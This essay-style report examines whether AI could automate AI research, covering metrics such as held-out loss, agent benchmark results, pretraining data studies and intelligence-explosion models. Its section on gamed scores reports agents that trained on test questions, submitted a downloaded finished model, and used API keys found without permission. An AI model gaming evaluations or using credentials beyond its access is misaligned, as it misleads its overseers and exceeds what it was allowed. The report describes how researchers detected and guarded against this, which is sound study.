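Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether models could reinvent 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They trained three small open models to stop recalling an algorithm, then gave them a programming problem that needed it. Each model got 128 attempts per algorithm, could run code, and received feedback on its failures. Without hints, the three models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms and never found the other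 nine. Dijkstra's method was among the easier ones, and the best model found it 88% of the time.

Without feedback, the models in the experiment soon gave up on hard problems and wrote shorter and shorter attempts. Feedback kept them working and raised their success rate, but it didn't let them recover any additional algorithms in the test that isolated its effect. Step-by-step instructions helped far more, raising the best model's average success rate from 35% to 73%, which suggests that it could often carry out an idea it couldn't find.

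These models had at most 12 billion parameters and are much weaker than the ones that now solve famous open problems, so the nine failures provide little evidence of what the best AI can do. But the test was easier than inventing the transformer in two ways. The models had not completely forgotten the missing algorithm, and the instructions specified how fast it had to be, which revealed that a solution existed.

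A model can spoil this kind of test by recognising the discovery even when its name is hidden. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model could tell which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with disguised ones, compared with 50% for guessing. It always got relativity right, however, because the formula is recognisable under any names. The attention formula would probably be just as easy to recognise.

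#### Predicting the next paper from earlier ones

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and Gao, 2026) comes closer to testing Douglas's argument. It gives a model the papers that a later paper built on and asks it to predict the later paper's main idea. The researchers collected 17,000 such cases in eight fields and used them to train a small model with reinforcement learning. A separate model that predicts citations rated the trained model's ideas above the untrained version's 68% of the time. So training can make models better at combining ideas, at least by this measure. But the test supplies the right earlier papers, and choosing such papers from everything published in 2015 would have been much of the work of inventing the transformer.

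Real research doesn't come with such a selection. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research problems from 30 papers and found that they did worse on papers published after their training data ended. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tested models that are now old, found that agents often couldn't match known improvements in training a small language model, even with a detailed explanation of the changes.

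*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes an automated search for new model designs that better supports Patel's view of how AI research progresses. The system took 52% of its design ideas from human papers and 38% from analysing its own earlier experiments, and came up with about 10% independently. Among its best designs, the independent share fell to about 7% and the share from its own experiments rose to 45%. The system could look up everything humans had already published, so its results don't show whether it would have found the transformer in 2015.

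## Pretraining data: can AI research be scored automatically?

An AI can only do research without people if a computer can check whether an idea has helped. Mathematics has proof checkers for this, and Patel thinks AI research has good substitutes. His main example is held-out loss.

### How held-out loss works

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every token). To measure held-out loss, researchers run the model on new text and note the probability *p* it gave to each word that did come next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results over all *n* words:

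loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Suppose a company trains one model with recipe A and another with recipe B, then tests both on a sentence that begins "The dog" and continues "chased its tail". With invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| Next word | Probability from A | −ln *p* | Probability from B | −ln *p* |
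|---|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| its | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| tail | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **1.46** | | **1.41** |

Recipe B wins, although it did worse on "chased". A real test averages over far more words, so luck matters less. A fair test also gives both recipes the same held-out text and about the same compute.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project turns this into a task for AI agents. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the setup, in which an agent gets a small training program and a fixed time to reach the lowest loss it can. The agent can change almost everything about the model and its training, but not the held-out text or the scoring code. Without that restriction, it could get an excellent score by training on the held-out text.

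Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) built on Karpathy's project in *Auto-Research Arena*. They gave agents nine goals, such as a smaller model or less memory, and each trial trained a model for at most ten minutes on one GPU. A further search combined the discoveries into a new recipe. In an hour-long run, it reached a held-out loss of 0.9112 bits per byte, about 2% lower than the original recipe's 0.9295 at essentially the same model size. Bits per byte is the total loss, in base-2 logarithms, divided by the length of the text in bytes, so researchers can use it to compare models that split text into different tokens.

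Held-out loss is quick to measure and hard to dispute. But it's difficult to tell from the loss alone how much more useful a model with a 2% lower loss would be. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Athanor* that models with similar losses can differ in ability, and that post-training has no similarly quick proxy. Post-training is everything a company does after pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text) to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. It has several stages, each with a loss on its own scale, so researchers have to train a model and then test what it can do.

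### Patel's other tests

In his reply to critics, Patel suggests three tests that would still make sense if companies stopped using today's kind of language model. The tests are how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, whether an AI trained only on text up to 1700 could work out general relativity, and how many open mathematical problems an AI solves.

The video game test is probably the most useful of the three for everyday research. It measures how quickly an AI learns, which Patel stressed as a weakness in 2025, and games can be scored automatically. Ege Erdil told Patel he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, by next year. After that, researchers would have to compare systems by how many hours of practice they need to win, rather than by whether they win. The main way to inflate the score is to train an AI on thousands of other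 games until a new one is mostly familiar. The AI would then score well because of past practice, not because it learns better. To prevent this, someone would have to continually invent new kinds of games and keep them secret.

The 1700 test would be far more expensive, because each new learning method would need its own training run on old text. It would also give researchers almost no guidance, because if two systems both failed to find relativity, they couldn't tell which came closer unless physicists graded the attempts. Later text could also leak into the training data, as it did with talkie, and spoil the result. Passing the test might be convincing evidence of general intelligence, but researchers couldn't use the test to choose quickly between two training recipes.

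Solutions to open mathematical problems are much harder to fake, since a computer can check the proofs. But solving them can be expensive, as it was for Navier–Stokes, and the supply of problems is limited. Systems tend to solve the easiest problems first, and once a proof is public, later models can learn it. A system that solves 9% of this year's list isn't necessarily better than one that solves 5% of next year's. A company could also get its system to solve more of the problems by training it heavily on mathematics, without improving it at anything else.

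Held-out loss is the only measure quick enough to compute thousands of times a week, but it is also the furthest from what Patel cares about. An automated researcher would probably use it to screen ideas and run the slower tests only on the few that do well. This is sensible, but it would miss ideas that make a model learn faster without making it better at predicting text.

### Cindy Wu's objection and the problem of gamed scores

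In a reply on X, Cindy Wu argues that Patel's essay skips the hard part. Somebody has to define a metric that an AI can't game before the AI can improve it, and Wu calls this "most of the game of making AGI". Turning a vague aim such as good judgement into something a computer can score takes data and practice environments that people have to build, and building them badly leads to expensive fixes later.

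Her worry is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI researchers usually call this reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

This has already happened in automated AI research. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, ten hours on one GPU and internet access to improve the model's score on a test. Some agents trained the model on the test questions. Some downloaded a finished model from the company that had made the original and submitted that instead. Others found API keys for paid models and used them without permission to generate training data. These methods can raise the score without being better ways to train a model.

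Rank and colleagues used another language model as a judge. When it detected cheating in a run, they gave that run the untrained model's score. They also gave the agents a list of rules. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures reward hacking in machine-learning tasks, suggests that several of these rules are so specific that they may have been added to close loopholes found in preliminary experiments. If so, people were finding the loopholes one at a time, much as Wu would expect.

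An agent can game a benchmark without breaking any rules. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that times a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on the chip) on one fixed input. An agent can write a kernel that is very fast on that input but no good on others.

Zhou and colleagues had a milder problem that didn't involve cheating. Their agents ran 255 full evaluations and kept the models with the best scores, some of which were partly due to luck. When the agents retested 23 of the best models, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later scores. The average difference was only 0.4 points, so retesting a few models was enough to correct for it.

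Their project also shows how to protect an experiment better. The agents couldn't use any outside model or reach the scoring program, and the system removed test questions from the training data. After the experiment, Zhou and colleagues scored the final models on a second set of tests that the agents never knew about. Wu is right that building an environment like this takes a good deal of human effort, but her objection is weaker because the same system can now run many experiments, so the work doesn't have to be repeated for every discovery.

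Patel answers that good metrics already exist, and that better learning methods tend to raise scores on many of them at once, as the transformer did. He also cites reasoning models, which researchers first got working on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems and which turned out to be useful for much else. This suggests that scoring an agent's work on tests the agent never saw is a decent defence against gaming, because a real advance should raise those scores too, while training on the answers to one test improves the score on that test alone.

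The defence is weaker if all the tests miss the same abilities. Zhou and colleagues tested mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, instruction following and multi-step action, and in each case a program could mark the answer. None of these tests would detect whether a model had become better at choosing a research direction or working with the same people for six months, and adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't change that.

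### What improved pretraining between 2019 and 2025

In the recorded reply, Farrens accepted the point about metrics but still didn't see where the data would come from. Patel answered with a study that he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, published as *pretraining progress is mostly data*.

Researchers tested how much of the progress in pretraining came from better data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was the OLMo-2 recipe and UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection. They trained small models on all 49 combinations of recipe and text at one compute budget, and on some of them at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations.

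Patel and Han couldn't use held-out loss for the main comparison because the models were trained on different kinds of text. A model trained on Reddit links would have an advantage on held-out Reddit links. They used OLMES instead, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. Held-out loss, Patel's favourite metric, was therefore of little use for comparing data, which turned out to matter most.

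They then worked out how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the score of an older one:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Saving in compute | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Better model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

At the study's combined yearly rate, changes to the data and the recipe together reduce the compute needed about 15-fold over six years. If the separate savings multiplied, the reduction would be 44-fold, so the two kinds of progress seem to overlap a lot. Patel and Han call them mostly independent because adding one effect for data and one for the recipe explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the two could have mostly independent effects on test scores and still overlap in how much compute they save.

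The result may not hold for the models that companies sell. Even the largest training budget was less than half of what the bigger transformer used in 2017. Small models have limited capacity, so filtering out low-quality training text helps them a lot. A very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves so little that the model has to train on it dozens of times. Patel and Han also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, which a study of small models can't measure.

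At the study's largest budget, the recipe for a model called NeoX did worse than GPT-2's on the benchmarks but had a lower held-out loss on one collection of web text. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmarks. An automated researcher would have to decide which metric to trust.

Beren Millidge had made the general claim before Patel, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). But he also saw signs that algorithms were starting to matter more again, including reinforcement learning, which had finally begun to work well for language models. He partly credited data for that too, because models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks by themselves and so had something to learn from.

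### Who has to produce the data

Patel concludes from the study that machine-learning researchers can improve data without being experts in anything else, which seems right for filtering. UltraFineWeb trained a program to predict which text would improve a model. Researchers who know no chemistry can test whether a filter keeps the good chemistry pages by training one small model with the filter and one without it, then comparing the two. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could run this kind of test, so progress on data might speed up a lot once AI does the research.

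In the reply, Patel gives better synthetic data (text written by AI) as the other main source of improvement. The study doesn't support this half of his answer, because he and Han didn't test synthetic data. They also didn't test data from human experts.

Experts matter much more after pretraining. Data companies hire specialists to design practice environments, as invertedpassion describes. For a cross-border leveraged buyout, in which an investor borrows money to buy a foreign company, a specialist would assemble the documents and spreadsheets and write the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments, and the industry producing them is now worth about $10 billion.

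Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives other examples. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for AI to learn from. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has moved from crowds of ordinary workers to people with professional qualifications. Patel and Han themselves attribute much of the last two years' gains to reinforcement learning, the stage that uses these environments. So Patel's inference is strongest for pretraining, which has recently mattered less.

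But his argument depends on AI automating AI research before fields like investment banking, and AI companies already employ experts in AI research. Forethought makes a similar point about an intelligence explosion once it is under way. If AI is weak at some research task, the company can watch it fail at real work and build practice material for that task, without hiring bankers or waiting for a hospital to share its records.

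Forethought thinks a shortage of data could plausibly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but very little material that demonstrates good research taste. Companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job. Patel's inference therefore applies to work that is easy to score, but the missing data is about research judgement, which Greenblatt says current models lack.

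Filtering also can't produce anything better than the best of what people have written. Forethought calls this limit the "human-quality ceiling". To get past it, AI would have to make better training material than any expert could, for instance by thinking about each example for a long time. Forethought expects the ceiling to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. It adds that companies are already close to the ceiling in many areas, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

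### How well AI agents do AI research

Agents have improved a lot at the parts of AI research that people can score. In Rank and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9%. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, averaged 17.1%, and Opus 4.6 had the best score in the March 2026 paper, at 23.2%. The companies' own finished versions of the small models used in the tests scored 51.1%.

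Some of the improvement from 7.5% to 23.2% may have come from the agents teaching the models how to lay out an answer, since the untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. The agents did best on narrow skills. One of them trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at function calling, in which a model has to write a correct command for another program. Google's own version scored 67%.

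Seven months later, Zhou and colleagues reported a much stronger result. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours post-training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, using public data and no research advice from people. The table shows the results in per cent, with the hidden tests in the last column.

| Model | Maths | Logic | Code | Knowledge | Instructions | Multi-step action | Average | Hidden tests |
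|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 8.9 | 10.3 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 35.3 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' version | 38.4 | 63.0 | 51.1 | 70.4 | 85.2 | 95.6 | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen's standard version | 44.2 | 79.5 | 45.1 | 64.1 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen's reasoning version | 62.7 | 92.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 | 85.8 | 93.1 | 80.5 | 63.0 |

On average the agents matched Qwen's standard version, including on tests they didn't know existed. They did clearly worse in logic but made up for it in multi-step action. Qwen's reasoning version was well ahead of both.

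Better agents explain only part of the jump since March. Zhou and colleagues' agents used about 3,100 GPU-hours, roughly 300 times as many as a single run in *PostTrainBench*, and they started with working training code. The experiment cost about $11,800, and about $8,000 of that went toward gaining the last six points.

The agents' work fits Patel's picture of AI research as persistence and combining known ideas. They chained four standard methods and swapped models with each other. One agent noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself in the tests, where it always chose the most likely next word. In training, the model chose words partly at random and rarely got stuck, so it never learned to avoid the repetition. The agent switched a quarter of the practice attempts to the test setting and rebuilt its set of training problems, and the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

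The four agents were much less careful about the content of their data. They threw out examples with the wrong format or length but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. John Schulman told Patel in September that models can't check themselves well enough. All four agents also settled on the same public dataset within an hour and tried few alternatives. Much of the public data they used came from stronger models, which a company at the frontier doesn't have.

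Elaborate ways of organising agents don't reliably help either. Chen and colleagues compared six methods, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. A simple one, which makes one change at a time and keeps whatever works, came second with both models. The agents still found some large savings. The best result shrank a model from 50 million parameters to 13 million, though the smaller model was allowed to score slightly worse than the original.

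Each of Zhou and colleagues' agents spent 87% of the experiment waiting for computing jobs to finish and under 4% reasoning about what to do next. If the agents had thought twice as fast, they would have finished about 2% sooner. A smarter agent could have saved much more time, but only by choosing better experiments.

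## From GPT-3 to GPT-6: could one year hold six years of progress?

Patel thinks that once AI matches the best human researchers, one year will bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, and people were using GPT-6 by September 2026, a little over six years later. The acceleration factor would therefore have to average about six over Patel's year. METR's estimate for Anthropic today is about two, and it covers only well-scoped tasks.

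Progress could start the year more slowly and make up for it later. Six months at three times and six months at nine times the old rate would add up to six years of progress.

### Software would have to replace years of growth in compute

During the six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6, companies increased training compute as well as doing research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* attributes most of AI's improvement to more training compute and better software. Researchers often combine the two into "effective compute", the amount of compute a company would have needed to get the same result with the old software.

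Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden write in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, or a millionfold over six years. In 2025 Patel put the growth in actual training compute at more than fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, actual compute grows about 4,100-fold over six years, and software accounts for the remaining factor of 244, or about 2.5 a year.

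Nobody can build six years' worth of data centres in one year. If training compute still grows only fourfold during Patel's year, software has to become 250,000 times as efficient. At the normal rate of 2.5-fold a year, that would take almost 14 years. So fitting six years of overall progress into one requires software to improve about 14 times as fast as normal, or 15 times if training compute doesn't grow at all.

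These numbers are rough, and the requirement could be higher. Patel and Han's study of small models found that better data and recipes together improved efficiency only about 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, software would need about 30 years to become a million times as efficient. But the study left out reinforcement learning, which has recently contributed a lot.

Software efficiency may also have a limit. Forethought estimates that after AI takes over the research, efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent progress. At the low end, fitting six years of progress into one, as Patel forecasts, would use up the entire gain. Nobody knows the limit well. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman doubts an estimate that extrapolates today's rule for balancing a model's size against its training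 data, because the same extrapolation implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Suppose AI does all the research on a constant number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists measure the balance between these effects with a number called *r*. Each time the total research ever done doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times.

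Say *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling of total research takes 12 months. Efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The second doubling takes twice as much research as the first, but there are now 2.3 times as many researchers, so they finish in 12 × 2 / 2.3, or about 10.4 months. If *r* is 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.74-fold, and the second doubling takes 13.8 months. Continuing in the same way gives:

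| Doubling of total research | Months, *r* = 1.2 | Efficiency afterwards | Months, *r* = 0.8 | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 2.3× | 12.0 | 1.7× |
| Second | 10.4 | 5.3× | 13.8 | 3.0× |
| Third | 9.1 | 12× | 15.8 | 5.3× |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 28× | 18.2 | 9.2× |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 64× | 20.9 | 16× |

At exactly 1, every round takes 12 months. Above 1 progress speeds up, and below 1 it slows down, though it doesn't stop.

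With *r* at 1.2, the rounds shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years, which can't happen in reality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that the standard economic models leave out the time needed to go around the loop once. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if this "generation time" falls rapidly towards zero, but a large training run takes weeks or months.

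Progress can also keep accelerating without becoming infinite at any finite date. Suppose successive doublings of efficiency took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months. Each would be shorter than the last, but their total time would still grow without limit as the doublings continued.

Patel's forecast requires much less than infinitely fast progress. OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in three numbered generations, so the year he forecasts could consist of three generations of four months each. That is much faster than in the past, but it leaves some time for training.

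### Published estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research behind it grew. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for several fields of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected these and other results and added his own.

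Tadepalli relies mainly on how much less computing a model needs to reach a given score on a set of graduate-level science questions, and combines this with three estimates from training. Together they suggest that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 on the same scale. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an *r* of 1.07.

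The last column of the table applies the feedback model to Patel's year. It shows how fast software would have to be improving on the first day of fully automated research for efficiency to rise a millionfold within a year on the same chips. Each rate is a multiple of 2.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range | Starting speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 85× |
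| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 10× |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6× |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5× |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 2.3× |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 | – |

Most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1, so they can't establish whether progress would speed up or slow down. They also depend on poor data. Ho and Whitfill warn that measures of both the work that goes into AI software and the resulting improvement are very imperfect. Tadepalli measures research input by counting staff. If research input actually grew at 1.15, the top of his range, *r* would fall to 0.8.

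An *r* slightly above 1 isn't enough for Patel's forecast. If *r* is 1.07, software would have to improve ten times as fast as usual from the first day. If *r* is 1.89, it would have to start at 2.3 times the usual speed, which is no higher than Cotra's estimate of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are already improving. That doesn't mean Patel's year has begun, because the model assumes that AI does all the research, and people still do much of Anthropic's.

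#### Better researchers as well as more of them

The standard model treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he adds a second condition, that AI must learn new research tasks quickly enough as well as become more efficient. Otherwise the tasks that only people can do will hold up all the others, however many AI researchers a company runs.

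He measures this with METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute.

On these numbers, the return from learning new tasks is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Like *r*, it has to be above 1. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He says this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws.

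Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. The AI companies have much better data on the rate of improvement than anyone else.

Forethought used a simulation too, along with its own judgement. It estimates about a 60% chance that software alone packs more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it packs in more than ten. Patel's six years lie between these, so Forethought would presumably consider his forecast possible but not close to certain.

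### Experiments that nobody can hurry

Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments, which many sceptics consider the real limit.

Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry, and AI does everything else *s* times as fast. The overall speed-up is:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/*s*)

If *s* is 10, research goes 3.6 times as fast, and if *s* is 100, it goes 4.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, research could go at most five times as fast. To go six times as fast, the waiting would have to take less than a sixth of the original time. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, agents spent 87% of their time waiting for computing jobs, so faster thinking alone could have made them at most 1.15 times as fast.

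But the waiting time can shrink. A better researcher may need only half as many experiments, which would raise the limit from five to ten. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and a company with enough chips can run many experiments at the same time.

It can also use smaller models for its experiments, but it might then miss discoveries like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Another example, according to Tillman and Davidson on Forethought's podcast, is mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word.

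#### How far labour can replace compute

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats research effort as a combination of compute for experiments and "cognitive labour", the thinking that people or AI systems do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a company short of chips can make up for it with more thinking, but if σ is below 1, extra thinking helps less and less, and the shortage of chips eventually limits progress.

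Nobody knows which is the case. According to Tadepalli, estimates for AI research run from no substitution at all to easy substitution. He uses 0.61 for a closely related quantity, how well one research task can stand in for another, with a range of 0 to 0.83. The 0 is the theoretical case of no substitution, and the other two figures come from an economic model by Epoch AI. Models of this kind rely on how easily machines have replaced workers across the economy, which may be a poor guide to AI research.

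The difference between 0.61 and 0.83 matters a great deal. The next table shows the largest speed-up in software progress that unlimited labour could produce if compute for experiments stayed constant, using the weights in Greenblatt's model (0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute).

| σ | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2.2× |
| 0.61 | 3.5× |
| 0.83 | 49× |
| 1 or more | No limit |

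Fitting six years of progress into one, as Patel forecasts, would require software progress about 14 times as fast as usual. At 0.61, no number of AI researchers could achieve this without much more compute for experiments, but at 0.83 the required speed is well below the maximum they could reach.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a fair account of the sceptics' argument that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works because machine learning is an empirical field. It then argues that thinking can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than estimates from other fields suggest, and concludes that there is a good chance compute won't slow an intelligence explosion until its late stages.

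If σ is 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, six years of progress in one year looks quite achievable. Making software progress 14 times as fast would take about 120 times as much labour. Patel writes that today's AI systems already work at about ten times human speed, and that automated researchers wouldn't stop at night (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). At that speed, one automated researcher working all 168 hours of the week would do the work of about 42 people with 40-hour weeks. A company would need about three of them for each of its present researchers, and it could probably run many thousands.

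No AI company has ever had 120 times as much labour for the same amount of compute, so there is no evidence that Greenblatt's formula still holds at that ratio. The disagreement about σ therefore seems more important for Patel's forecast than whether *r* is 1.1 or 1.3.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

In September the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a guest post for the economics writer Noah Smith. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

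If the loop sustains itself when Yudkowsky's *k* is 1, Naam's figure implies that *k* is 0.1 to 0.2 today. All the later rounds together would add only 11% to 25% to the first improvement. This result and the estimates of *r* above 1 could both be correct, though they seem to conflict. In the model behind *r*, AI does all the research, whereas today's loop also depends on people, and better software doesn't create more of them. Naam doubts that even fully autonomous research would lead to runaway progress, but the figure comes from current data, so it is weaker evidence about that case.

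Smith summarises Naam's case in four points, and the first is that AI can still automate only short pieces of research. OpenAI's own data support this, since its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. Patel responds by pointing to mathematics, where AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. If agents now succeed about half the time at three-hour tasks, and that length doubles every 131 days, as in METR's trend, they would succeed at 40-hour tasks at the same rate in roughly 16 months. Naam replies that real research is harder than benchmark tasks, so the trend may not hold there.

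Naam also argues that each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, agree that each unit of progress has become more expensive. They conclude from their model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

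People who expect fast progress accept all of this. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of total research still takes twice as much work as the last, and progress accelerates anyway because the number of AI researchers grows faster. The two sides disagree about whether that growth is fast enough, and the published estimates of *r* are too uncertain to settle it. Naam's argument about money and chips is stronger, because more AI researchers can't supply the extra hardware, even if they supply the extra thinking for free.

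Later evidence most weakens Naam's last point, that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. He published it on 27 September, less than six weeks before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Garicano and Imas also find that progress has accelerated. Some of the acceleration may reflect higher spending, though, and that part would be weak evidence of the loop's strength.

The two sides also disagree about how much running many agents would speed up research. Charlie O'Neill told Patel in September that, as optimists see it, once an agent is even 0.1% better than every human at AI research, a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies, which will overcome every other bottleneck. Smith reports that Naam answered this kind of argument in a follow-up post, arguing that large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe. Suppose a hundred agents duplicate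 so much of each other's work that they make only ten times as much progress as one. If the same pattern holds, a million agents make only a thousand times as much progress as one.

Lambert makes a similar argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects more repetition and waste as companies add agents and compute, and thinks progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. That would rule out a runaway explosion, but not necessarily Patel's six years of progress in one year, which would only require a line six times as steep as the old one.

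## From AI research to every field: would the gains carry over?

Even if a year of automated research produced six years of progress, that progress would still have to improve AI at the jobs it does badly today. For example, Patel can't use GPT-6 as his video editor, even though it can solve a Millennium Prize problem.

The idea that AI research is the only job worth automating first predates Patel's essay. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He expected superintelligent researchers to then turn to other fields, solve robotics soon, and make large advances in science within years.

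### Jim's objection and Patel's reply

In a comment on the essay, a reader called Jim asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI "in and day out". Jim, who has such a job, wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Many people would probably agree with him. In a September Axios column, *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) called the technology "underwhelming in daily use" but thought its trajectory terrifying.

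Patel agrees with Jim about what AI can do now. He says it is worse than people at almost everything. It does well at well-scoped coding, but he says that is a small fraction of IT, which he puts at 1% of the economy. But AI research is unusual because its product is better AI, so a system that is useless to Jim could still help build a successor that is useful to him.

Jim's experience is therefore weak evidence against the forecast. People in ordinary jobs might see little change until shortly before AI could replace them, and so have few chances to test Patel's claim in advance. Jim could still check whether each new model does his work better than the last. If several generations improved enormously at mathematics but hardly at all at his job, that would count against Patel's last step.

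### Methods have carried over more easily than skills

As evidence that gains spread, Patel cites the transformer's success beyond translation, the usefulness of reasoning models beyond mathematics and code, and GPT-6's lead over GPT-3 at nearly everything. In the first two cases, the method spread most clearly. A transformer trained only to translate German can't produce images, so someone had to train another one on pictures. AI companies have likewise taken reasoning training beyond mathematics partly by buying practice tasks from experts in other fields.

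The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-6 doesn't isolate the effect of better methods, because between 2020 and 2026 companies also used far more compute and gathered more data from many kinds of work. In Patel's compressed year, automated researchers might discover six years' worth of methods, but hospitals and law firms would produce only one year's worth of experience for AI to learn from.

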